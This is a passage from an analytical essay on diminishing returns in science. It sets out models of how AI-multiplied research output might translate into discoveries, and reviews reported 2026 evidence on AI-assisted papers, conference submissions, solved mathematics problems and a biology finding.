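They tested the argument on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in the Web of Science, divided into 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it in a given year. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

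The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates for fields of different sizes, with the last column derived from the one before it. They count a paper as highly disruptive if its disruption score is in the top 5%. That score is subject to the problems with missing and lengthening reference lists.

| Papers published in the field that year | Papers with a disruption score above zero | Highly disruptive papers | Number of highly disruptive papers |
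|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The number quadruples over the first tenfold increase in papers, slightly more than a square root would predict. It rises by two thirds over the second, slightly less than a fourth root would predict. These figures compare fields and years of different sizes, so they do not trace the growth of any one field. They do show that the thinning is more severe in larger fields.

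Chu and Evans also found that the ranking of the 50 most cited papers becomes more stable as a field grows. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. Part of this rise occurs because chance affects rankings less when citation counts are large. If two leading papers in a small field have expected counts of 20 and 25 citations a year, chance will often reverse their order. In a field 100 times as large, the expected counts would be 2,000 and 2,500, and chance would almost never reverse them. Chance is a poorer explanation for why, in the largest fields, the most cited papers lose no citations from one year to the next on average, while papers just outside the top 1% lose about 17%.

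Papers that reach the top of a large field also get there faster. Among papers published in 1980, those that entered the most cited 0.1% took a median of nine years to do so in a field of 1,000 papers, and less than a year in a field of 100,000. Chu and Evans infer that scholars in large fields no longer discover important work gradually by following references, so a paper that doesn't become famous at once hardly ever does.

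Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have already made its most accessible discoveries. Chu and Evans therefore separate the effect of size from that of time in the paper's *Supplementary Information*. With the calendar year and subject held constant, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw figures imply a rise of about 0.25 for the same increase, so these controls remove nearly two thirds of the apparent effect of size.

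They also checked whether newcomers were responsible, which bears on the talent explanation. When electrical engineering grew tenfold, the same author became about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper in the top 1%. The size of the field when an author first published made little difference. So established scholars change their habits as a field grows, and less able recruits can't fully explain the pattern. But the increase is about six points when individual authors aren't tracked, so most of it reflects differences between authors that the study does not explain.

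Sensible authors would also keep citing old papers if new ones really were less important, so this evidence does not show that readers overlook good work. To separate recognition from nature, experts would have to read neglected papers from small and large fields without knowing their citation counts, and judge how many were first-rate. No study has done this on a large enough scale to answer the question.

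If more papers only mean harder problems or weaker authors, they can lower the share of first-rate results but not the number. Only the recognition explanation implies that publishing more papers could reduce the number of discoveries that anyone notices, because papers would be competing for attention. Chu and Evans warn of something like this, and suggest that universities reward fewer and deeper papers and that leading journals give more space to work outside the canon. In their estimates, however, the number of highly disruptive papers is still rising when a field publishes 100,000 papers a year, so even the largest fields do not seem to have reached the point of decline.

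## What multiplied AI output would yield under each position

Some forecasters expect AI to produce a century of scientific progress within a decade. Whether that is possible depends on which return curve is right, and on whether AI produces more research of the present kind or better research.

### A century in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an early statement of the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it would achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100.

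Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Ten a year would give a century's worth of discoveries in a decade. He doubts that AI could fit a century's worth into a single year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and cells and animals grow at a fixed speed.

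In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the forecast to technology as a whole. They think the ten years after AI matches human researchers will more likely than not bring a century's worth of progress. They measure a century by the rate of progress over the last hundred years, whereas Amodei measures it by what people would achieve in the future without AI.

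### What a tenfold jump yields

At 5% growth a year, close to the rate since 1952, cumulative output multiplies about 131-fold in a century. Under logarithmic returns, matching that century's first-rate findings in a decade would require the same 131-fold increase in cumulative output, or growth of about 63% a year. In the tenth year, science would produce more than three billion papers, about 1,000 times as many as in a normal year.

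A tenfold jump in yearly output is more modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers at roughly ten million. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed would double that workforce, and at 100 times human speed they would make it 11 times as large. Suppose, then, that yearly output jumps tenfold and keeps growing 5% a year for ten years:

1. Set cumulative output at the start to 1. Normal growth would take it to 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63, adding 0.63.
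2. Ten times as much yearly output adds 6.29, so the total reaches 7.29.
3. Under logarithmic returns, the decade is worth ln 7.29 / ln 1.05 = 41 normal years.
4. Under square-root returns, the past century raised the square root of output from 0.087 to 1, a gain of 0.913. The decade raises it from 1 to 2.70, a gain of 1.70, which is 1.9 times as much.
5. Under proportional returns, the past century added 0.99 and the decade adds 6.29, which is 6.3 times as much.

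The table repeats the calculation for other jumps. It gives the decade's first-rate results as a multiple of the past century's.

| Jump in yearly output | Cumulative output after ten years | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Proportional returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Fourfold | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| Tenfold | 7.3 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Hundredfold | 64 | 0.85 | 7.7 | 63 |

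Anthropic's own researchers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the figure as likely overstated. If the same gain quadrupled every scientist's published output, a decade would produce nearly as many first-rate findings as the past century under square-root returns, but only 26 years' worth under logarithmic returns.

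All three curves give the same result by Amodei's yardstick, because they depend only on cumulative output. At 5% growth, cumulative output would take 41 years to reach 7.3 times its present level, so a tenfold jump brings forward the discoveries of the next 41 years. The curves differ in how many discoveries those years would have contained. Under proportional returns, the next century would bring 131 times as many discoveries as the last, so compressing it into a decade is a far more ambitious goal than repeating the last century.

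### How the logarithmic gain fades

Under logarithmic returns, most of the gain comes early. In the first year after a tenfold jump in output, the literature grows by 50% instead of 5%. After that, the same yearly output adds a smaller percentage each year because the literature is larger. The next table gives the number of first-rate results in a single year under logarithmic returns, compared with a normal year.

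| Year after the jump | If yearly output keeps growing 5% | If yearly output stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Under logarithmic returns, if output stays flat at its new level, the pace of discovery returns to normal in the 19th year and keeps falling, although science still produces ten times as many papers as before the jump. If output keeps growing at 5% a year, the pace never drops below normal, but the lead over science without AI never exceeds 47 years, the time normal growth takes to multiply output tenfold. With the same growth, science would eventually make 3.2 times as many discoveries a year as it would have without AI under square-root returns, and ten times as many under proportional returns.

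Under Rescher's law, a lasting acceleration therefore requires output to grow faster, not just to reach a higher level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the rising difficulty of research may be "perhaps only a minor friction", because hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would surely have a noticeable effect. But a million AI researchers working at human speed would add only a tenth to the present workforce. The argument holds only if AI researchers are much faster or better than people, or if their numbers keep multiplying.

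### Why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more

MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect them to keep multiplying. Their model makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is 3/4, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is 2.4, because research becomes harder as technology advances.

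To make progress ten times as fast, effort must first jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power 3/4 is ten. Research then also becomes harder ten times as fast, so effort has to grow 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

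They reach this figure with a model that, like Rescher's, has diminishing returns. They measure progress as percentage growth in productivity, so steady progress takes exponentially growing effort. If output also grew fivefold a year, Rescher's formula would give about 330 years' worth of first-rate results in a decade. The forecast depends mainly on whether useful research could grow that fast.

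In a footnote to the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher assumption, that the pace of progress grows only as the logarithm of the number of researchers. As more researchers work at once, they run out of tasks they can do side by side and have to wait for experiments. Ten-million-fold effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". The pace would reach 13 times normal only at the end of the decade. With steady growth in effort, it would average about seven times normal, giving 70 years' progress. This estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of research. The logarithm here applies to the number of researchers at a given moment, whereas Rescher's applies to everything science has produced so far, so both could slow the same science.

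### Waiting for experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratories and equipment by raising the required increase in cognitive effort to 10,000-fold. In their formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes instead that research consists of many tasks and that slow ones hold back the rest. He counts telescopes and microscopes as machines, along with AI, and asks how much progress speeds up as machines take over more tasks and get better at them.

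His formula implies a limit on the pace of research even if AI does its tasks instantly and for free. The limit depends on the share of tasks people still have to do and on how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. The table compares this limit with the pace of research done entirely by people on the same budget.

| Share of tasks AI performs | Limit if no task can compensate for another | Limit if tasks can partly compensate (θ = −1 in the formula) |
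|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gets the same tenfold limit by assuming that 10% of scientific work is insight that has to come one step at a time. It notes that this matches Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in 5 to 10 years. The match is not independent support for his forecast, because the limit depends on the assumed share. A share of 20% would limit the speed-up to fivefold, and 5% would allow twentyfold.

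A model without such limits can give a very different answer. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat scientific productivity as the product of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Although they warn about bottlenecks, a tenfold improvement at any one stage of their model raises productivity tenfold, even if testing gets no faster. They also cite Charles Jones's calculation that automating all cognitive labour without limit would raise economic output by only 50%, because cognitive labour makes up about a third of the economy and the other two thirds would hold output back.

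### More output or better output

The calculations so far assume that AI papers are as useful as earlier ones. A paper that repeats known results adds no information in Rescher's sense. If nine tenths of the extra papers were redundant, a tenfold jump in output would raise useful yearly output only 1.9-fold. The decade's yield would fall from 41 years to 16 under logarithmic returns, and from 6.3 times the past century's to 1.2 times under proportional returns. Redundancy lowers the yield more under proportional returns because each redundant paper would otherwise have contributed more.

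Redundancy is a particular danger if many AI systems think alike. Evans (2026) argues in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that ten thousand people studying AI do not explore ten thousand directions if they converge on one paradigm. Copies of a single model might converge even more closely.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, challenge the forecast of a century of progress in a decade. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) says their argument concerns a gap between production and progress. Publications have multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have flattened, and AI will widen the gap if it speeds up production without removing whatever holds back progress. This is a good reason not to infer more discoveries from more papers, but it is not evidence that AI can only produce more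 papers, since it might also remove some of the obstacles.

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, and estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. AlphaFold's creators shared a single Nobel Prize. By a fixed standard, each structure that helps someone design a drug is a useful result, however many others exist. By a moving standard, the method was the discovery, and the 200 millionth structure added very little.

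AI could also improve the chance that each attempt succeeds, but a one-time improvement has the same effect as a one-time jump in output. In the records model with an exponential tail, making every draw ten times as likely to beat a high standard amounts to making ten times as many draws, so the lead again never exceeds 47 years. If AI doubled that chance every year, records would eventually arrive at about 14 times the normal pace, even with no growth in the number of draws.

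Better selection can help when testing is expensive. Suppose AI proposes a million designs and a laboratory can test 1,000. With the same exponential tail, AI that reliably included the best of the million designs in those 1,000 would double the quality of the result compared with choosing the 1,000 at random.

### Copying average and exceptional researchers

Elitists, as Jonathan and Stephen Cole were in 1972, would expect very little from copies of an average scientist and a lot from copies of the best. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a paper by a scientist with a personal factor, Q, of 10 is over 2,000 times as likely to reach 200 citations as one by a scientist with a Q of 1.2.

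If AI could match the best researchers, a small number of copies could replace them. Braben credits 300 researchers with transforming twentieth-century science. If each worked for 40 years, they did 12,000 years of research in total, which 1,200 copies working at human speed could match in a decade. A data centre running millions of copies would have far more talent than this, so the limits would be experiments and the supply of problems.

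*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models what happens when genius stops being scarce. Questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, and the value of their work falls steadily with distance from it until it reaches zero. Geniuses can answer any question from first principles, but at a cost that rises with the square of the distance.

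Suppose routine workers can go at most 0.2 from the known answer, and geniuses have a cost equal to twice the square of their distance from it. The table shows the value of an answer.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Advantage of the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the model, a manager with only a few geniuses does best by using them just where routine workers start to fail, which leaves the most distant questions unanswered. Hiring more routine workers achieves nothing, because they already answer every question they can. With enough geniuses for every question, the average value of an answer rises from 0.20 to 0.83. This illustrates the elitist position, but the model does not add new answers to the stock of knowledge, so it cannot show whether geniuses would use up the good questions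 or create more of them.

Amodei believes that discovery depends on exceptional people. A few researchers, often the same ones repeatedly, make the major discoveries in biology, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. He also argues that many discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

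The repeated success is weak evidence because it may partly reflect good laboratories, and the long delay is even weaker evidence. We know CRISPR was worth pursuing because it worked, but biologists in the 1980s had thousands of other curious facts to choose from, most of which led nowhere. A very able AI might still have had to test many of them.

In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf agrees that a few great discoveries account for most progress, but he doubts that current methods will produce an AI Einstein and expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He was an excellent student who found he was a mediocre researcher, and he thinks geniuses differ from top students because they ask questions that contradict what everyone has learned. AI developers, however, train and test their models on questions with known answers.

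On Wolf's view, even an AI that proved famous conjectures might not make the most important discoveries, because someone else had posed the questions. This may be too strict, since a proof can open a field. But Wolf identifies a real gap in the case for copying geniuses, because we would need to know that the AI has the abilities that made those people exceptional, not just those that exams measure.

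Copies are also less useful if they all fail on the same problems. If 50 researchers each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%. Ending the scarcity of exceptional researchers may therefore require many different kinds of AI researcher as well as many copies.

### What each explanation of thinning predicts

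If first-rate results become rarer because scientists have already made the accessible discoveries, AI of ordinary ability should meet the same diminishing returns as people, but sooner. The gains should be large at first and fade as AI makes the discoveries that current methods allow. They should also vary by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. Amodei observes that particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, as Rescher's account of instruments would predict.

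AI could still help by making instruments cheaper. In the earlier example of Rescher's arms race, each level of instruments costs ten times as much as the last, and $111 billion buys six levels and 60 findings. If AI cut every cost to a tenth, the same money would buy about one more level. If each level instead cost twice as much as the last, $111 billion would buy 16 levels and 160 findings. Returns would still be logarithmic, but they would diminish much less steeply.

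Some evidence suggests that AI improves the tools of research. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that work combining AI with supercomputers is more likely to be both highly novel and highly cited. But laboratories with supercomputers may be better funded, and a correlation cannot show that the tools will keep improving fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

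If first-rate findings thin out because later recruits are less able, AI should stop the thinning as long as new copies are at least as able as the researchers already at work. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point using Ekerdt and Wu's finding that expansion lowered researchers' average ability. Part of what looks like duplicated effort may be the weaker performance of later recruits, and AI copies do not get worse as their number grows. If doubling AI effort therefore doubled the pace of research at a given level of technology, a century of progress in a decade would take about 290 times the present effort by MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, instead of 620 times. The increase would still be large because research still gets harder under the formula.

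Under the recognition explanation, the result depends on whether AI writes papers or reads them. If AI only writes them, human readers will have more good work to find in the same amount of time, and may notice hardly any more discoveries than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing about political decisions, compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison also applies to a scientist trying to follow a field.

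If AI can also judge papers well, it could produce gains before doing any research. In the extreme case, discoveries have grown in proportion to output and only their recognition has been logarithmic. The literature of a million papers in the opening table would then contain 10,000 first-rate results, of which readers have recognized 150. AI could look for the other 9,850 in existing papers. If a capable AI reader searched the neglected literature and experts agreed that almost nothing in it was first-rate, missed recognition could not explain much of the thinning.

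Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, expects any acceleration to take longer than AI leaders predict. He compares their forecasts to the productivity paradox, the long period when companies bought computers but national productivity did not visibly rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a lag of a few years is possible, but say it would delay a century of progress in a decade rather than prevent it. Slow early progress therefore fits all three explanations, and a better test is whether the gains fade once AI is widely used.

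## What AI-assisted research has produced so far

AI has increased the number of papers scientists write, and the evidence for this covers most fields. The evidence on first-rate results is much narrower. It is strongest in mathematics, where AI systems and the people working with them resolved famous open problems at dozens of times the usual pace in the second half of 2026.

### More papers per scientist

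*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* estimates how much more researchers publish once they start writing with AI. The Cornell group had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and used the differences in wording to recognize AI-assisted abstracts in later papers. They compared researchers' publication rates before and after their first AI-assisted paper with those of similar researchers who showed no sign of using AI. Output rose by 36% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (life sciences) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from easier writing in English.

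These figures may be too high. The study counts authors as adopters from the month of a detected paper, so they are more likely to join the group during a productive spell. The Cornell group acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. On the other hand, their data end in June 2024, before much more capable models appeared.

They also found that good writing had become a less reliable sign of good research. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal. This does not mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, but editors can rely less on prose to judge manuscripts at a time when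 they are receiving more of them.

AI had a more encouraging effect on reading. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened a wider range of documents than those who came through Google, including more books and more papers with few citations. If readers overlook good work because they have too much to read, AI search could help them find it.

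Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied AI as a research method rather than a writing aid, and over a longer period. They identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. The advantage remained when they compared only scientists with similar early careers, although they say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

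However, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers on a kind of map, with similar papers close together, and measured how far equal-sized batches spread across it. Batches of AI papers spanned 4.6% less distance than batches of other papers. Like Milojević's count of concepts in titles, this measures the variety within a fixed number of papers, so scientists who publish three times as much could still cover a wider range of topics in total.

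Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They regard dense citation among such papers as characteristic of an emerging field. New fields can keep total returns proportional to research output even when returns within each field are logarithmic. If AI mostly adds papers to established fields with plenty of data, as Hao and colleagues suspect, it will push those fields further along the flat part of their curves. But most of their evidence concerns older kinds of AI, and they left out mathematics and computer science.

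### Twice as many submissions

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The programme committee had limited each author to five papers but still expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions.

In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve or make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee feared that it would get too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. Authors must therefore put their names on submissions, post them publicly and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining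 the work. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

The committee reports that submissions to two other theory conferences also grew in one year, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS. Submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. These figures don't measure quality, and the committee was only predicting that there would be mediocre papers. The committee also described AI as able to solve important problems, so the new submissions could include more first-rate results as well as more weak ones.

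### Production without progress

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?*, published in 2025, predicted that AI would raise production much more than progress. They compared the usual plans for AI in science to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. If scientists already publish more than they can absorb, faster writing and analysis will only add to the backlog.

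They also thought AI could do harm. Researchers in many fields had used machine learning without understanding it and published results that were too good to be true, often because information from the test data had leaked into the training data. AI could also keep a bad theory in use for longer. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth could improve their predictions by adding more circles to the model, and with AI they might have done so for much longer before anyone looked for a better theory.

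The growth in submissions and the loss of good prose as a signal fit this argument well. In a study of AI and creativity, Ding, Lawson and Shapira cite another finding that fits it. Grant proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health, but differed less from earlier research.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared AI papers with others in a sample of over a million publications from 2004 to 2024. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the most creative tenth, which is a large difference given that about 10% of all papers do. If AI only helped people write more routine papers, AI papers should have been less likely than average to reach it.

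Part of the advantage may come from fashion, because papers about AI attract citations whether or not they are good. Like any test based on a top percentage, the study cannot show whether science as a whole produced more creative work. It found that researchers who applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problems were more likely to introduce new concepts.

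Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could therefore be right about the average laboratory but wrong about what AI can do at its best. A list of important problems that existed before AI could solve them is more useful for judging AI's best work than papers and citations are.

### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and recorded when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025.

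Techno | Phil | oSoph's blog post *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes the analysis's figures for the 300 most-discussed problems. Of these, 95 were solved in 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with AI and seven by people alone. According to the post, mathematics made about 25 years' worth of progress in six months, which is 50 times the normal pace. Amodei had predicted a tenfold acceleration in biology.

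Ranking problems by mentions has two advantages over most tests of a first-rate result. Mathematicians chose which problems to discuss long before they knew which ones AI would solve, and no committee limits how many can be solved in a year. The number solved could have risen at any time, unlike the number of Nobel Prizes, but it hardly rose until 2026.

The ranking favours problems that are old, easy to state or assumed in many other proofs, because these collect more mentions. It would leave out a new theory that no one had thought to ask for. The post also reproduces a chart of how the top 100 has changed over time, so other problems evidently replace those that leave. After a year in which dozens leave, the replacements will be less discussed than the problems they replace, and solving 32 of the new top 100 would be a smaller achievement.

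ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems in pairs, on criteria such as how central each is to its field and what a solution would make possible. A statistical model then turns the comparisons into a ranking. This method can identify important problems that few papers mention. But the language models come from companies that are also trying to solve the problems, and they may share blind spots with the systems that produce the proofs.

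The most famous result, and a first-rate one by almost any standard, is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, and the positions of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved it on November 20, 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof.

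The largest batch came from OpenAI, which released results on 372 open problems on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The company describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The 372 include 90 of the 500 problems on the ProofAtlas list, and Leech and colleagues rate at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for exceptions. In djbinder's ranking, counterexamples similarly make up a fifth of AI results in the top 300 and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

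Experts were impressed by the results, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short comments from mathematicians in the days after the release. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". The proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later. A count of great results in 2026 might include both, although a textbook written in 2050 may need only the full proof because it supersedes the weaker result.

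### What the jump means for each position

The three return curves predict how many famous problems mathematicians should have solved in those six months. Suppose the mathematical literature grew 5% a year from 1992 to 2025, or 5.3-fold, and that mathematicians solved 32 top-100 problems in that time, slightly more than the true number. Suppose also that the yearly output of mathematics papers tripled in the second half of 2026, as submissions to ICLR did. That would be a much bigger rise than at STOC, but six months of it would enlarge the literature by only about 7%.

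| Return curve | Top-100 problems expected in six months | Growth in the whole literature needed for 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.3 | 5.3-fold |
| Square-root | 2.0 | 2.4-fold |
| Proportional | 2.8 | 1.8-fold |

None of the three curves comes close to explaining the jump, and the logarithm does worst. Even under proportional returns, mathematicians would have had to expand their subject's entire literature by 80% within half a year to produce it. The jump is therefore not evidence for proportional returns. Under all three curves, the chance of a first-rate result depends only on how many papers already exist, but AI seems to have changed that chance directly.

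A defender of logarithmic returns could say that papers are the wrong thing to count, because an AI system can try thousands of approaches and publish only the one that works. If returns are logarithmic in the amount of useful work, 32 solutions in six months would mean that total work on these problems had grown 5.3-fold, so AI had done a little over four times as much as all mathematicians before it. Nobody has measured this, but it is not absurd. On the same assumption, the next 32 solutions would need another 5.3-fold increase, which would take about a year if AI research effort grew fivefold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario.

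This version of the logarithm is hard to refute, because "useful work" can be whatever amount makes the curve fit. But it does predict that the pace will drop quickly if the amount of computing AI companies use for mathematics levels off and the models stop improving.

Rescher's arms race against nature fits the events better than his formula does. Mathematicians had little equipment to upgrade, and AI may be the first instrument to open a large new region for them. Rescher did not expect one level of instruments to yield more in six months than the previous 34 years had, or to do so cheaply. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each OpenAI result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. Even if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total would be about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, far less than a mathematician's annual salary. These figures exclude the cost of building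 the model, which may be enormous.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed for the elitist position. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old high school student solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop. People outside the elite can now produce results that used to require rare ability. But they depend on a few models from a few companies, so AI systems rather than people may now be where the production of first-rate mathematics is concentrated, more than ever before.

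There is also a little evidence about whose work those systems use. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who responded to OpenAI's release, recognized his favourite technique in its solutions to two very different problems, along with two specialized papers that had applied it. The Coles believed that lesser papers are easy to replace, but an AI that can draw on the whole literature could find a use for papers that almost no one cites. That would make the Ortega hypothesis truer of AI research than it was of physics in 1972. One mathematician's comment is not enough to establish this, but researchers could test it by checking the reference lists of several hundred AI proofs.

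The success rate is the important number for the proportional position. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues note that the company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, in which case we can't use either rate to predict the results on the next 4,000. An equal-odds rule would hold for AI only if new problems continued to be as important as the old ones and no harder.

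### A one-time harvest?

The limited supply of unsolved problems is the main reason to doubt that the pace of 2026 can last. Mathematicians had spent more than a century stating problems they could not solve. AI may have reduced this stock very quickly, and once it is gone, progress will depend on how fast new problems appear. If nothing replaced the 32 problems that left djbinder's top 100, the other 68 would last another 13 months at the same pace.

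Open problems are also unusually convenient for AI because a mathematician has already chosen a question worth asking and stated it precisely, which is a large part of the work in most research. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". He describes, with some irony, how anyone can now paste a problem from a respected mathematician's list into a chatbot, add a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two.

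In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes, and asked what made them special. Three months later, this focus on Erdős problems looked too narrow, because OpenAI's results came from most broad areas of mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis had resisted the best mathematicians for 167 years.

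This rules out the idea that AI has solved only the easy problems, but the gains could still be a one-time burst. A new tool can let people solve problems that no one could solve before, including the most important ones, while the supply of such problems remains limited. Similarly, in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems with widely varying difficulty, a sudden increase in ability lets researchers solve every problem up to a new level of difficulty, and after that the pace depends on how fast ability keeps growing.

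The run of results could continue if AI systems keep improving, which would bring harder problems within reach, or if proofs raise new questions as good as the ones they answer, as they often have in the past. But VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda, suggest the first strategies and have to make sense of the answers. If people remain the source of good questions, posing problems could become the slow step. Hao and colleagues had the same worry about the natural sciences, where they thought AI was helping researchers solve known problems more than create new ones.

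The most useful evidence for deciding between these possibilities will come from problems that mathematicians first state in 2027 or later. If AI solves the important ones within months and new ones of similar importance continue to appear, the harvest reading is wrong. It is probably right if the number of solutions falls while the models are still improving.

Some mathematicians would object to measuring progress by counting solved problems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes Bill Thurston, a Fields Medallist, who said that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding rather than theorems by themselves. On this view, a long proof that no one understands adds to output but contributes little to progress, even if it settles a famous question.

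Aaronson (2026) gives a partial reply in *The Mathocalypse*. He knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do many new things with those ideas, some of them practical. He notes that AI could also do the understanding and applying, though he would prefer to keep human understanding at the centre. Bessis and Aaronson agree that much of a proof's value comes from what people learn from it, and differ more over whether people will learn it.

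### A disputed discovery in biology

Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell whether AI has made a first-rate discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the one behind CRISPR gene editing. That is about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

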